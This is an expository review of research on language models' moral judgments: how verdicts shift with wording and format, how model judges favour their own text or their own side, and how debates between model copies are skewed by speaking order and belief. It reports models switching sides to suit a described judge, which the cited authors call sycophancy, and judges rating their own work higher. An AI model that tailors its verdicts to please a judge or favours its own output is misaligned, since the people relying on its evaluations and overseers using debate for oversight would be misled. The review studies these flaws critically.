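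The gap between topics could also partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". On the American topics, "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore look far more consistent about national parks than about euthanasia, without having a view on either. This tendency wouldn't affect consistency across paraphrases of a single question, where "yes" keeps its meaning, but models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics there too.

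Moore and colleagues leave open whether inconsistency is bad. For example, their comparison across a topic treats "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Should euthanasia be legal?" as questions that should get similar answers, though many people would, for good reasons, answer them differently.

### Retelling the story, then changing the instructions

The idea of moral scaffolding comes from a larger experiment with Reddit posts. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two researchers at Berkeley collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole" and asked four models whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways.

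Surface edits removed a sentence or added an irrelevant one, for instance about the weather. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." Point-of-view edits either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person but replaced the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault?"

Separately, the researchers changed the instructions but kept the story the same. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions separate from the user's message. In the most drastic version they gave no instructions, and another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The top row shows the percentage of posts on which three runs of the original prompt did not all give the same verdict.

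| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three repeated runs) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion edits | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
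| No instructions | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |

The researchers conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than random noise does. This is roughly right, but their noise baseline is inflated because it uses three runs, which have more chances to disagree than a single comparison does. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the effect of surface edits exceeded even this baseline.

The point-of-view result is much larger than noise. Moving to the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person version, which kept the narrator's point of view, changed 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's language. Readers of that forum decide that most narrators are not at fault, and a model that recognises the format may do the same. The researchers also describe fitting the judge's instructions to each format, so the instructions may have changed along with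 the story.

Changing the instructions is the cleaner test because the story stays the same word for word, so it's hard to see a moral reason for a changed verdict. When the same instructions moved to the system prompt, GPT-4.1, the steadiest model across repeated runs, changed 39% of its verdicts, and Claude changed 11%.

The table doesn't quite support the researchers' further claim that the format of the evaluation matters more than anything else they varied. They took the rates for instructions from 100 original posts chosen to include equal numbers of each verdict, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Verdicts blaming the other party are the most stable, so the smaller sample contains a larger share of the cases that flip easily. The 55% for no instructions also includes errors in sorting the replies. When two people sorted 100 of them, they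 agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, but on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time.

Even with those errors, the models were much less likely to blame the narrator alone when given no instructions. On the larger set of 1,200 original and edited posts, they did so in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, and in 9.2% when given no instructions. In the uninstructed cases, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A model could therefore reassure someone who asks it about a quarrel, even though it would blame him if a researcher asked for a verdict.

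Four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on those posts. Their verdicts were less consistent across formats when their reasoning included rechecking the conclusion, probably because the harder dilemmas prompted more rechecking.

### Keeping to one ethical theory

A model may change its verdict because it switches between moral theories, judging by duties in one version and by consequences in another. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by staying within one theory at a time. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, nine prompts: three in the spirit of deontology (duties and rules), three of utilitarianism (the best overall outcome) and three of virtue ethics (good character). Three fairly small models answered all 36 prompts. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into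 formal logic, with symbols for necessity, possibility and obligation, and the researchers checked each pair of answers for conflicts.

The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate, 7 of 9 pairs, was under one theory for a scenario in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her he is at the shops. Across all scenarios and theories, the published results show 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The rate is 25% for deontology. The paper gives an average of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, but its individual results give 19% and 8%.

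Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. One dementia prompt criticises the lie for breaking a universal duty to tell the truth and asks if "this" is morally correct. Another criticises telling the truth for putting a rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. Answering no to the first and yes to the second would be consistent, because both answers would mean that the child should tell her the truth.

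Llama's two answers are much alike, and most readers would call the difference between them one of phrasing. Both weigh honesty against comfort, and neither gives a firm verdict. The researchers judged that they didn't match because in one, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

A more basic problem is that two of the utilitarian prompts in a library scenario differ on the facts that matter most to a utilitarian, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe the variants as differing only in phrasing and framing. One states that money for small rural branches brings a huge gain in welfare, and another that spreading the money evenly will reduce library use across the city. A consistent utilitarian should change her recommendation when the expected outcome changes, so a model that gives different answers here may be applying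 the theory correctly.

The researchers never told the models which theory to use, because they wanted the wording to suggest it. An answer that mixes duties and consequences might show only that the model missed the suggestion. The study shows that small models can be swayed by whichever consideration a prompt puts forward, but not how often a model contradicts a theory it has adopted.

### Where a "yes" can come from

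Huang changed less than the other researchers did, keeping the story fixed and, in the main tests, varying only the question and the answer options. This makes it possible to distinguish between several causes that produce the same reply.

Suppose we give a model a dilemma about assisted dying and ask "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", and it answers yes. The answer may reflect the model's stance, which is whether it favours the action. But the model may instead tend to choose whichever option comes first, or prefer the word "yes". Or it may tend to affirm whatever a question proposes, even when it has to do so without using that word. Huang calls this last tendency verdict attachment.

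It takes more than one question to tell these tendencies apart. The table shows how four imaginary models, each with only one of the tendencies, would reply to six questions that together distinguish them. "Either" means the tendency gives no reason to choose.

| Question and options | Favours the action | Picks the first option | Drawn to the word "yes" | Affirms the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
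| Approve? Yes or no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Approve? No or yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Oppose? Yes or no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Oppose? No or yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Approve? A for no, B for yes | B | A | either | B |
| Oppose? A for no, B for yes | A | A | either | B |

All four models give the same answer to the first question. Reversing the options identifies the model that picks whichever comes first. When "approve" is changed to "oppose", only the model with a stance switches its answer to keep its position. The last two models give the same replies until letters replace the words as answer options. A full set of questions also swaps which letter stands for which answer, since some models favour "A" whatever it stands for.

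Real models can have several tendencies at once, so Huang works with probabilities. Let p₊ be the chance that the model supports the action when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the chance when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and pull = p₊ − p₋.

For example, a model might say yes 80% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action and 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. It then supports the action in 80% of its replies to the first question but only 40% of its replies to the second. Its stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which is mild support, and its pull towards "yes" is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the pull falls to 0.2 when "no" comes first, half the difference, 0.1, is due to position, and the average of the two pulls, 0.3, is due to the word itself.

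Of Huang's ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without a reasoning step, had the largest overall pull, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, though some of its planned comparisons are missing. About −0.70 of this was a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 a pull toward the second option. A model with a pull of −1 would say that it did not approve of any action and also that it did not oppose any. It would therefore seem to reject every action if asked only about approval, and to accept every action if asked only about opposition.

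GPT-5.6-Luna looked much better on the ordinary test, where its overall pull without reasoning was −0.08, which could easily be chance. But when letters replaced the words, its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest of any model. The effect also appeared with numbers and symbols.

This result depended on the design. The main tests changed only one word, swapping "approve" and "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang replaced the whole question, so that "yes" endorsed one course of action in one version and the opposite course in the other. Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The model may handle "approve" and "oppose" in a peculiar way and have no general tendency to affirm. The evidence for verdict attachment is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, but the evidence for the effects of words and positions doesn't depend on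 this result alone.

Reasoning before answering reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position, but the pull of the word remained.

Some of what looks like a change of opinion between roles could therefore come from the answer format. An answerer may have to say "yes" or "no", for example, while a judge has to pick between two texts. Showing the texts in both orders, as Radharapu and colleagues did with their debates, cancels a preference for the first or second text but not a preference for a particular word. To address this, Huang drops the fixed options and classifies free-text answers. Stances measured this way agreed well with the numerical ratings (typical correlation 0.87).

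### When a verdict ought to change

Many of these changes are arguably reasonable. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and asks if he was wrong. When an edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply sided with the narrator. The reader learns something about his attitude from his lack of doubt, and many people would judge him more harshly too. The two versions therefore aren't quite factually identical, although *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* describes them that way.

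The researchers accept that persuasion edits can add evidence, and that a change of point of view can affect how responsible or distant someone seems. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all kept the central conflict, but the rewriting could still shift the reader's sympathies. The 24.3% figure for point of view is therefore best read as an upper limit on unjustified changes from that source. Moore and colleagues controlled their paraphrases better, reading all 657 English ones on controversial topics and removing three that altered the meaning. No similar check covers their comparisons across a topic or the prompts in *Incoherent by Design?*.

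Huang keeps each story fixed, so changed facts can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions, but neutrality might. A person with no firm view could truthfully say that she neither approves nor opposes. Huang has two good replies. The pull toward "no" collapsed when letters replaced "yes" and "no", which shouldn't happen if the model were expressing neutrality. And when models could write freely, they almost always chose a course of action.

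It is also fair to say that some dilemmas are so finely balanced that a steady verdict would be false confidence. Instability does gather in such cases. In the Reddit experiment, a model that varied more across repeated runs of a story was also more likely to change its verdict after an edit. Huang describes the same pattern with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other, and σ turns the result into a probability. With invented values of 0.2 for both m and s, a model with no stance supports the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The push is the same in both cases, but it changes the verdict only when the model is close to undecided.

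Being undecided still doesn't justify following the wording. A model that finds a dilemma evenly balanced could say so, or choose each side half the time, whether the options are given as "yes or no" or "no or yes". Some models come close to this. On Huang's ratings, Sonnet 4.5 was nearly undecided on all 18 main dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning on 17, but the pull of the word was −0.70 for Sonnet and only −0.03 for GPT-5.4-mini.

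## Preference for its own text and for its own side

A judge that gives the same verdict under every wording can still be unfair to one of the texts. It may show self-preference, rating text it wrote above equally good text by others, or stance preference, favouring the side it already agrees with, whoever wrote the argument.

In several recent tests, language models acting as judges favoured their own text, but other tests showed no effect, and much of what early studies measured probably had other causes. The tests mostly use summaries, code, medical advice and everyday requests, so they are weak evidence about moral verdicts. When the judge has written both arguments itself, a preference for its own text can't help either side, though a preference for the side it agrees with still can.

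### Author, style and conclusion

Suppose GPT-4o compares its own essay on vegetarianism with one by Claude and picks its own. It may favour the essay because it wrote it. It may favour the short paragraphs and cited figures typical of its writing, and would have picked another writer's essay in the same style. Or it may favour the side the essay takes.

A two-by-two test could separate authorship from agreement. Researchers would first establish which side the judge takes, using several wordings. The judge's own model and another model would then each write an essay for both sides, and the judge would score all four. With invented scores out of 10, the result might look like this:

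| Author | Side the judge agrees with | Side the judge opposes |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Another model | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The judge scores its own essays 0.5 higher on either side, and it scores essays for the side it agrees with 1.0 higher, whoever wrote them. Both gaps could still reflect quality, so other judges, including some that lean the opposite way, should score the same essays. If they also score the first judge's essays 0.5 higher, those essays are probably better. A third model could then rewrite all four essays in one style. If that removes the first judge's 0.5 gap, the judge was responding to style, either because it likes the style of its own essays or because it recognized the author from it.

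When one model writes both arguments, only the top row of the table applies. Both essays get the 0.5 for authorship, which cancels out and leaves the 1.0 for agreement. Even then, a verdict doesn't isolate stance preference, because a model may write better for one side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), a model judge tended to rate arguments against the debaters' own prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments for them. If the same happens when a model judges its own essays, better writing on the opposing side could hide a stance preference.

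GPT-4o's many ties between a bare "yes" and a bare "no" avoid that problem, because one-word answers leave no writing to compare. Radharapu and colleagues varied the author only in the debater swap, and the tie rates from that swap don't show which side won.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran a test close to the two-by-two test, using questions with right answers. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question and explained their choice. Five of them then judged their own answers against a rival's, in pairs where exactly one answer was right. In a further step, the judge saw the option it had chosen with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's option with an explanation the judge had written.

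The three larger judges became more inclined to pick the rival's option once it came with an explanation they had written themselves. The two smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, tended to stay with their first choice, even though it was wrong. A larger judge's own wording can apparently lead it away from its conclusion. But larger models may also write better explanations, and in these cases the rival's option was correct, which presumably made it easier to defend.

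All four cells of the table occur in this experiment, but every comparison changes both the author and the conclusion. A full test would also compare two explanations by one author for different options, to isolate the conclusion, and explanations by two authors for the same option, to isolate authorship and style.

### Measuring self-preference against human raters

A judge that usually picks its own text may just write better than its rivals. Researchers can allow for this by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters:

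self-preference = P(judge picks its own text, when people prefer that text) − P(judge picks the other text, when people prefer the other text).

In an invented example, 100 pairs each contain one text by the judge and one by a rival. People prefer the judge's text in 60 pairs and the rival's in 40. The judge agrees with them on 54 of the 60 (90%) and on 28 of the 40 (70%), so its self-preference is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A judge that agreed with people 80% of the time in both groups would score 0, however often its text won.

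This measure fails when raters split evenly. Suppose half of all people prefer each essay on vegetarianism, and researchers ask one person about each pair. Chance then decides whether that person prefers the judge's essay or the rival's. A judge that picks its own essay 70% of the time will agree with about 70% of the raters who preferred its essay and 30% of those who preferred the rival's, so it scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The raters' answers don't affect this score, and any judge that picks its own essay more than half the time looks biased, even if it has good reasons.

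Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem. If ten people split five to five, the pair belongs to neither group and drops out, which leaves only the questions on which people lean one way. If they split six to four, the formula counts the majority as right, so a judge that sides with the minority looks biased whenever the minority prefers the judge's own text.

The score can also be high because the judge prefers a stance, rather than its own text. If a judge always sides with vegetarianism and its own essay argues for it in every pair, it scores 1.0, the maximum, when raters are evenly split, even if authorship has no effect on its choices. Researchers can prevent this by having the judge's model write the Yes essay in half the pairs and the No essay in the rest. The same judge then picks its own essay half the time and scores 0.

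### The first explanations

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. They proposed that self-recognition partly causes this preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, also in 2024, instead pointed to familiarity. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives each successive word a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, and at 1 in 20 it is 20. A model tends to write words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. According to Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the 2024 study found that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour text from other sources that resembles its own.

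Later work gives more support to the idea that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an answer and wrongly preferring it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference correlated more with self-recognition and output length than with perplexity. These correlations don't show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge asked which text is its own may simply pick the one it rates higher.

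### How much remains after a control

Some apparent self-preference is sound judgment, though some may be error. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on tasks with right answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that those answers were often better. Judges favoured their own wrong answers particularly on questions they had answered poorly.

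A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it. Suppose a judge picks its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is better, but guesses when its answer is worse because those questions are too hard for it. The formula above gives 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, even though the judge doesn't favour its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by changing the author. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a rival had answered correctly, and had the judge compare the two answers. They then replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the rival's answer and asked again. Self-preference is the excess

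P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer).

If both figures are 50%, guessing explains the whole result. If they are 50% and 40%, the excess is 10 points. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, an answer counts as "wrong" if a panel of other models preferred the rival's answer.

The team applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The models differed widely. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, which was 19 points above the control. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 28%, which was 2 points below the control.

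In the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 showed the opposite of a preference for its own text. It chose its own worse summary slightly less than half the time, but chose other models' worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time. The samples were small, with 59 comparisons for one collection of articles and 104 for the other, but the result still removes much of the support for the original finding that GPT-4 favours its own summaries.

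The 10.4% figure is easy to misread because Roytburg and colleagues counted all the probability a judge gave to its own wrong answers as apparent self-preference. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50% on that measure, so a good control was bound to remove a lot. Most of the models were small and dated from 2024, and the larger ones tended to have more excess self-preference left after the control. Qwen's 19-point excess would matter in any ranking of models.

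The control may also remove some of the effect of agreement. If the replacement reaches the same wrong conclusion, the judge agrees with it as much as with its own answer. When the team used only such replacements, the results were similar but less precise. This suggests that the remaining excess comes mostly from authorship or style, at least on these tasks. The control is harder to apply to a moral dilemma, because researchers would first have to say which answers are wrong.

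### Later tests of self-preference

Pombal and colleagues studied judging with rubrics, in which the judge decides whether a text meets each criterion on a list. They started with criteria that a program can check. A judge makes a favourable error when it marks a criterion as met but the text fails it. The researchers divided each judge's rate of favourable errors on its own output by its rate on the output of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

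GPT-5's ratio on programming tasks was about 20, the highest of the 12 judges. A judge can have a high ratio and still make few errors. One that wrongly passed 10% of its own failed tests and 0.5% of other models' (invented figures) would also get 20, and GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. When Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. On simple instructions, such as using no commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant effect, and GPT-5 was not one of them.

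The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Some of the criteria are subjective, such as whether a reply communicates well. Compared with a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, while Meta's Llama 4 models showed no strong preference for themselves. Self-preference was stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Moral verdicts probably resemble judgments of communication more than software tests, which is a reason to expect self-preference there too.

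Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference without relying on right answers. Twenty models answered 100 ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each response out of 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against equally good ones, in both orders. Its self-preference score was the share of pairs in which it chose its own text both times, minus a baseline. The baseline was the equivalent share for pairs written by two other models, with one text in each pair designated in advance as the target.

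LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, +0.307, because it chose its own text in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models scored significantly above zero, nine scored significantly below, and three were close to zero.

The baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for a style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. In a pair written by two other models, either text can be the target, so a judge with steady verdicts will choose the target about half the time, whatever style it prefers. Verdicts that flip with the presentation of the texts lower the baseline. A judge that favors bullet points and writes in them could therefore still get a high score even if authorship doesn't affect its verdicts.

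Negative scores are also ambiguous, because a flip counts against the judge's own text just as a loss does. Claude's baseline implies that it flipped on about 16% of the pairs by other models. It would have had to flip on about 61% of the pairs with its own text to reach 19.3% without favouring the other models. That is possible, but a real preference for their responses seems more likely. DeepSeek-R1 appears to have flipped on about 79% of the pairs by other models, so its score of −0.097 is little evidence of a preference either way.

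The two models that defined equal quality also differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same response, more than twice the margin of 0.25. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of 1,000 responses into groups of similar quality. Their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs.

Ansari and colleagues used newer models and a different control. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

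bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62.

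Because every judge ranks the same answer, the formula doesn't treat a high ranking as self-preference when all the judges agree that the answer is good. But it can't distinguish a model's preference for its own text from its preference for answers it agrees with. A model that favours taking a patient off a drug will give that advice as answerer and rank it higher as judge, even if it can't tell which answer is its own. The same would happen with moral questions, probably more often, since models could disagree about them without any of them being mistaken.

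*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant favouritism within any of three model families. It compared judges' scores with human scores for three answers to each question, then subtracted the human scores and the average preference of judges from other families. The remaining differences were at most 0.035 standard deviations.

The judging format may explain part of the disagreement. Apart from GPT-5's on code, the largest effects here came from judges comparing texts side by side, and Pombal and colleagues found pairwise judging clearly more prone to self-preference than rubrics or direct scores. They also found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise format but had judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices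 decided the winner. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

The judges in these tests were not told who wrote the texts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which judges were told, sometimes wrongly. To remove differences in writing style, the experiment had ten models repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about characters, settings, events and style, instead of writing anything themselves. The models' habits were still recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

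Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points on a 7-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. That fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them.

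The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and added a label, which was true half the time. The average scores were:

| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored about 0.43 points higher when the label named the judge as the source, whether or not the label was true. The rows are nearly identical because the researchers had matched the selections on quality. All ten judges showed this effect, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

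The effect was less uniform in a follow-up with research proposals, where the judge's own label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility. Neither task involved values.

Ansari and colleagues got a different result with real model names. When they told the judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. A name also carries a reputation, and a judge may not recognize the name as its own. A label such as "your own selection" tells the judge directly that the work is its own, so developers who have a model review its own work under such a label should expect the larger effect.

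### Hiding the author from the judge

A judge may still recognise its own style when the answers are unlabelled. Mahbub and Feng tried to prevent this by having another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The same edits affected verdicts much less when the judge compared two other models' answers, so the edits hadn't simply made the text worse. In a check of 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equally good.

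The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in its own style. They expected self-preference to shrink again, but it grew, and so did self-recognition. They think that without differences in style, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. The judge's paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's case, which would also increase self-preference.

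Hiding the author of an essay has limited value on contested questions. It can make a comparison between different models fairer, but when one model has written both essays, authorship gives neither side an advantage. The judge can still see which essay argues for vegetarianism, for example, and hiding that would mean removing the argument.

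## What debate between copies of a model changes

Debate is supposed to offset a judge's leaning by presenting a good case for the other side. But experiments so far suggest that how a debate is set up can matter as much as the arguments. Verdicts depended on who spoke first or last, on whether the instructions asked for agreement, and perhaps on which side the debater would have chosen. Copies of one model also became more willing to harm one person to help several when they discussed a dilemma together than the same model was on its own. Agreement at the end of a debate therefore doesn't show that the judgment has improved.

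### How a debater gets its side

Researchers usually assign the sides, so one copy has to argue for a position that the model would reject if asked directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied how this affects a debate. They wanted to test an assumption behind using debate for oversight, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater lies only if it argues for something it believes is false, so they first had to find out what each model believed.

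The researchers collected 300 questions: 50 MoCa vignettes, 200 dilemmas from a dataset called MoralChoice, and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were told to take a clear stance and answered each question five times. The researchers treated each model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145.

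"Belief" here means a stable answer to a forced choice. The filter also favours easy questions. The published examples include whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to mock a stranger's height in a shop, and few readers would say that people disagree about these.

In the debates where the speakers took turns, the researchers let one speaker choose its side after reading a description of the judge. They wrote each description by hand to clash with the model's belief. One model had put duty ahead of revenge, so they described its judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models switched sides far more often with such a description than without one.

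Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the debaters' instructions were to convince the judge and win, and a lawyer who could pick a side would also pick the one the jury favoured.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate under instructions to stay objective and never played the persona described to the debaters. The experiment therefore shows that a description of the judge changes which side a model picks, but not how a biased judge would affect the result. Personas given to the debaters themselves do seem to matter. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues varied the debaters' age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality across 131 relationship dilemmas, and found effects on both the opening positions and the outcomes.

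### Unequal advocates

Carro and colleagues paired each model with every other model, but never with a copy of itself, and gave each debater three turns of about 200 words. They rated the debaters with a version of the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, so the formula gives o3 about a 64% chance of winning. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and debates in which it argued against its belief. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their belief.

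If belief makes a debater more persuasive, copies of one model cannot debate on equal terms. They are equally skilled, but one argues for what they both believe and the other argues against it. One side is therefore argued more persuasively for reasons unrelated to its merits. On a factual question this might help, because a capable model's beliefs are usually true. On a no-consensus question, the advantage goes to whichever side the model's training favoured. Suppose, for illustration, that the copy arguing for the shared belief wins 60% of debates before an impartial judge. A model that leans towards vegetarianism would then produce a record of 60 to 40 in favour of vegetarianism, and a developer could easily mistake that margin for a difference in the strength of the arguments.

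However, the ratings don't show that belief is the cause. The two debaters argue opposite sides, so when one argues for its belief and the other argues against its own, both must believe the same thing. The first debater is then arguing for the side they both favor, such as refusing the bribe. That side may win because it is easier to defend, or because the judge agrees with it. A cleaner test would take questions on which two models disagree, have each argue the same side against the same opponent, and see whether the one that believes in that side does better.

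The judge's rulings suggest that the side being argued mattered a great deal. Each debater in the simultaneous debates argued both sides equally often, so a judge that simply followed the better debater would have chosen each side about half the time. Haiku, the judge, ruled 24 times on each question and on average chose the same side in 84.5% of its rulings. Radharapu and colleagues' debater swap lacked this question-by-question comparison. Carro and colleagues attribute the consistency to the judge's prior beliefs, but on a question about bribery, one side may just have the better case.

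Another model, GPT-5-chat, also compared arguments that one debater had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. As mentioned earlier, the arguments against the belief did better on clarity, relevance and evidence, even though the side making them tended to lose. They also attacked the opponent more.

The researchers suggest a parallel with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories. A debater with the harder side may also have more to prove. Haiku's verdicts didn't follow GPT-5-chat's ratings of argument quality, although the two judges may use different criteria.

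### The last word

In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round after seeing only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second debater also sees what the opponent has just written, and the opponent cannot answer the second debater's final reply. Carro and colleagues found that in five of their six pairings, the second debater won the sequential debates significantly more often than chance.

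The last speaker's advantage could come from an extra chance to rebut or from a judge that favours whatever it read last. Researchers can separate these explanations in a simultaneous debate by showing the judge the same arguments in the opposite order, but not in a sequential debate, where a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. In either case, the advantage has nothing to do with which side is right. A developer who uses sequential debate would need to run each question at least twice, with a different side speaking last, and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the speaking order decided it.

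### Copies that talk until they agree

Some systems have no separate judge, and the copies settle the matter among themselves. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model hold a six-round discussion and told them to work towards a shared judgment. No copy had an assigned side. In each round, every copy rated from 1 to 7 how morally acceptable an action was, and at the end each reflected on the discussion in private. The researchers compared these ratings with those of the same model working alone, for GPT-4.1 and five open models.

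The groups gave higher ratings to actions that harm one person to benefit several. This shift appeared in personal dilemmas, where someone causes the harm directly, for instance by pushing one person to save five, but not in impersonal ones, where someone might flip a switch with the same result.

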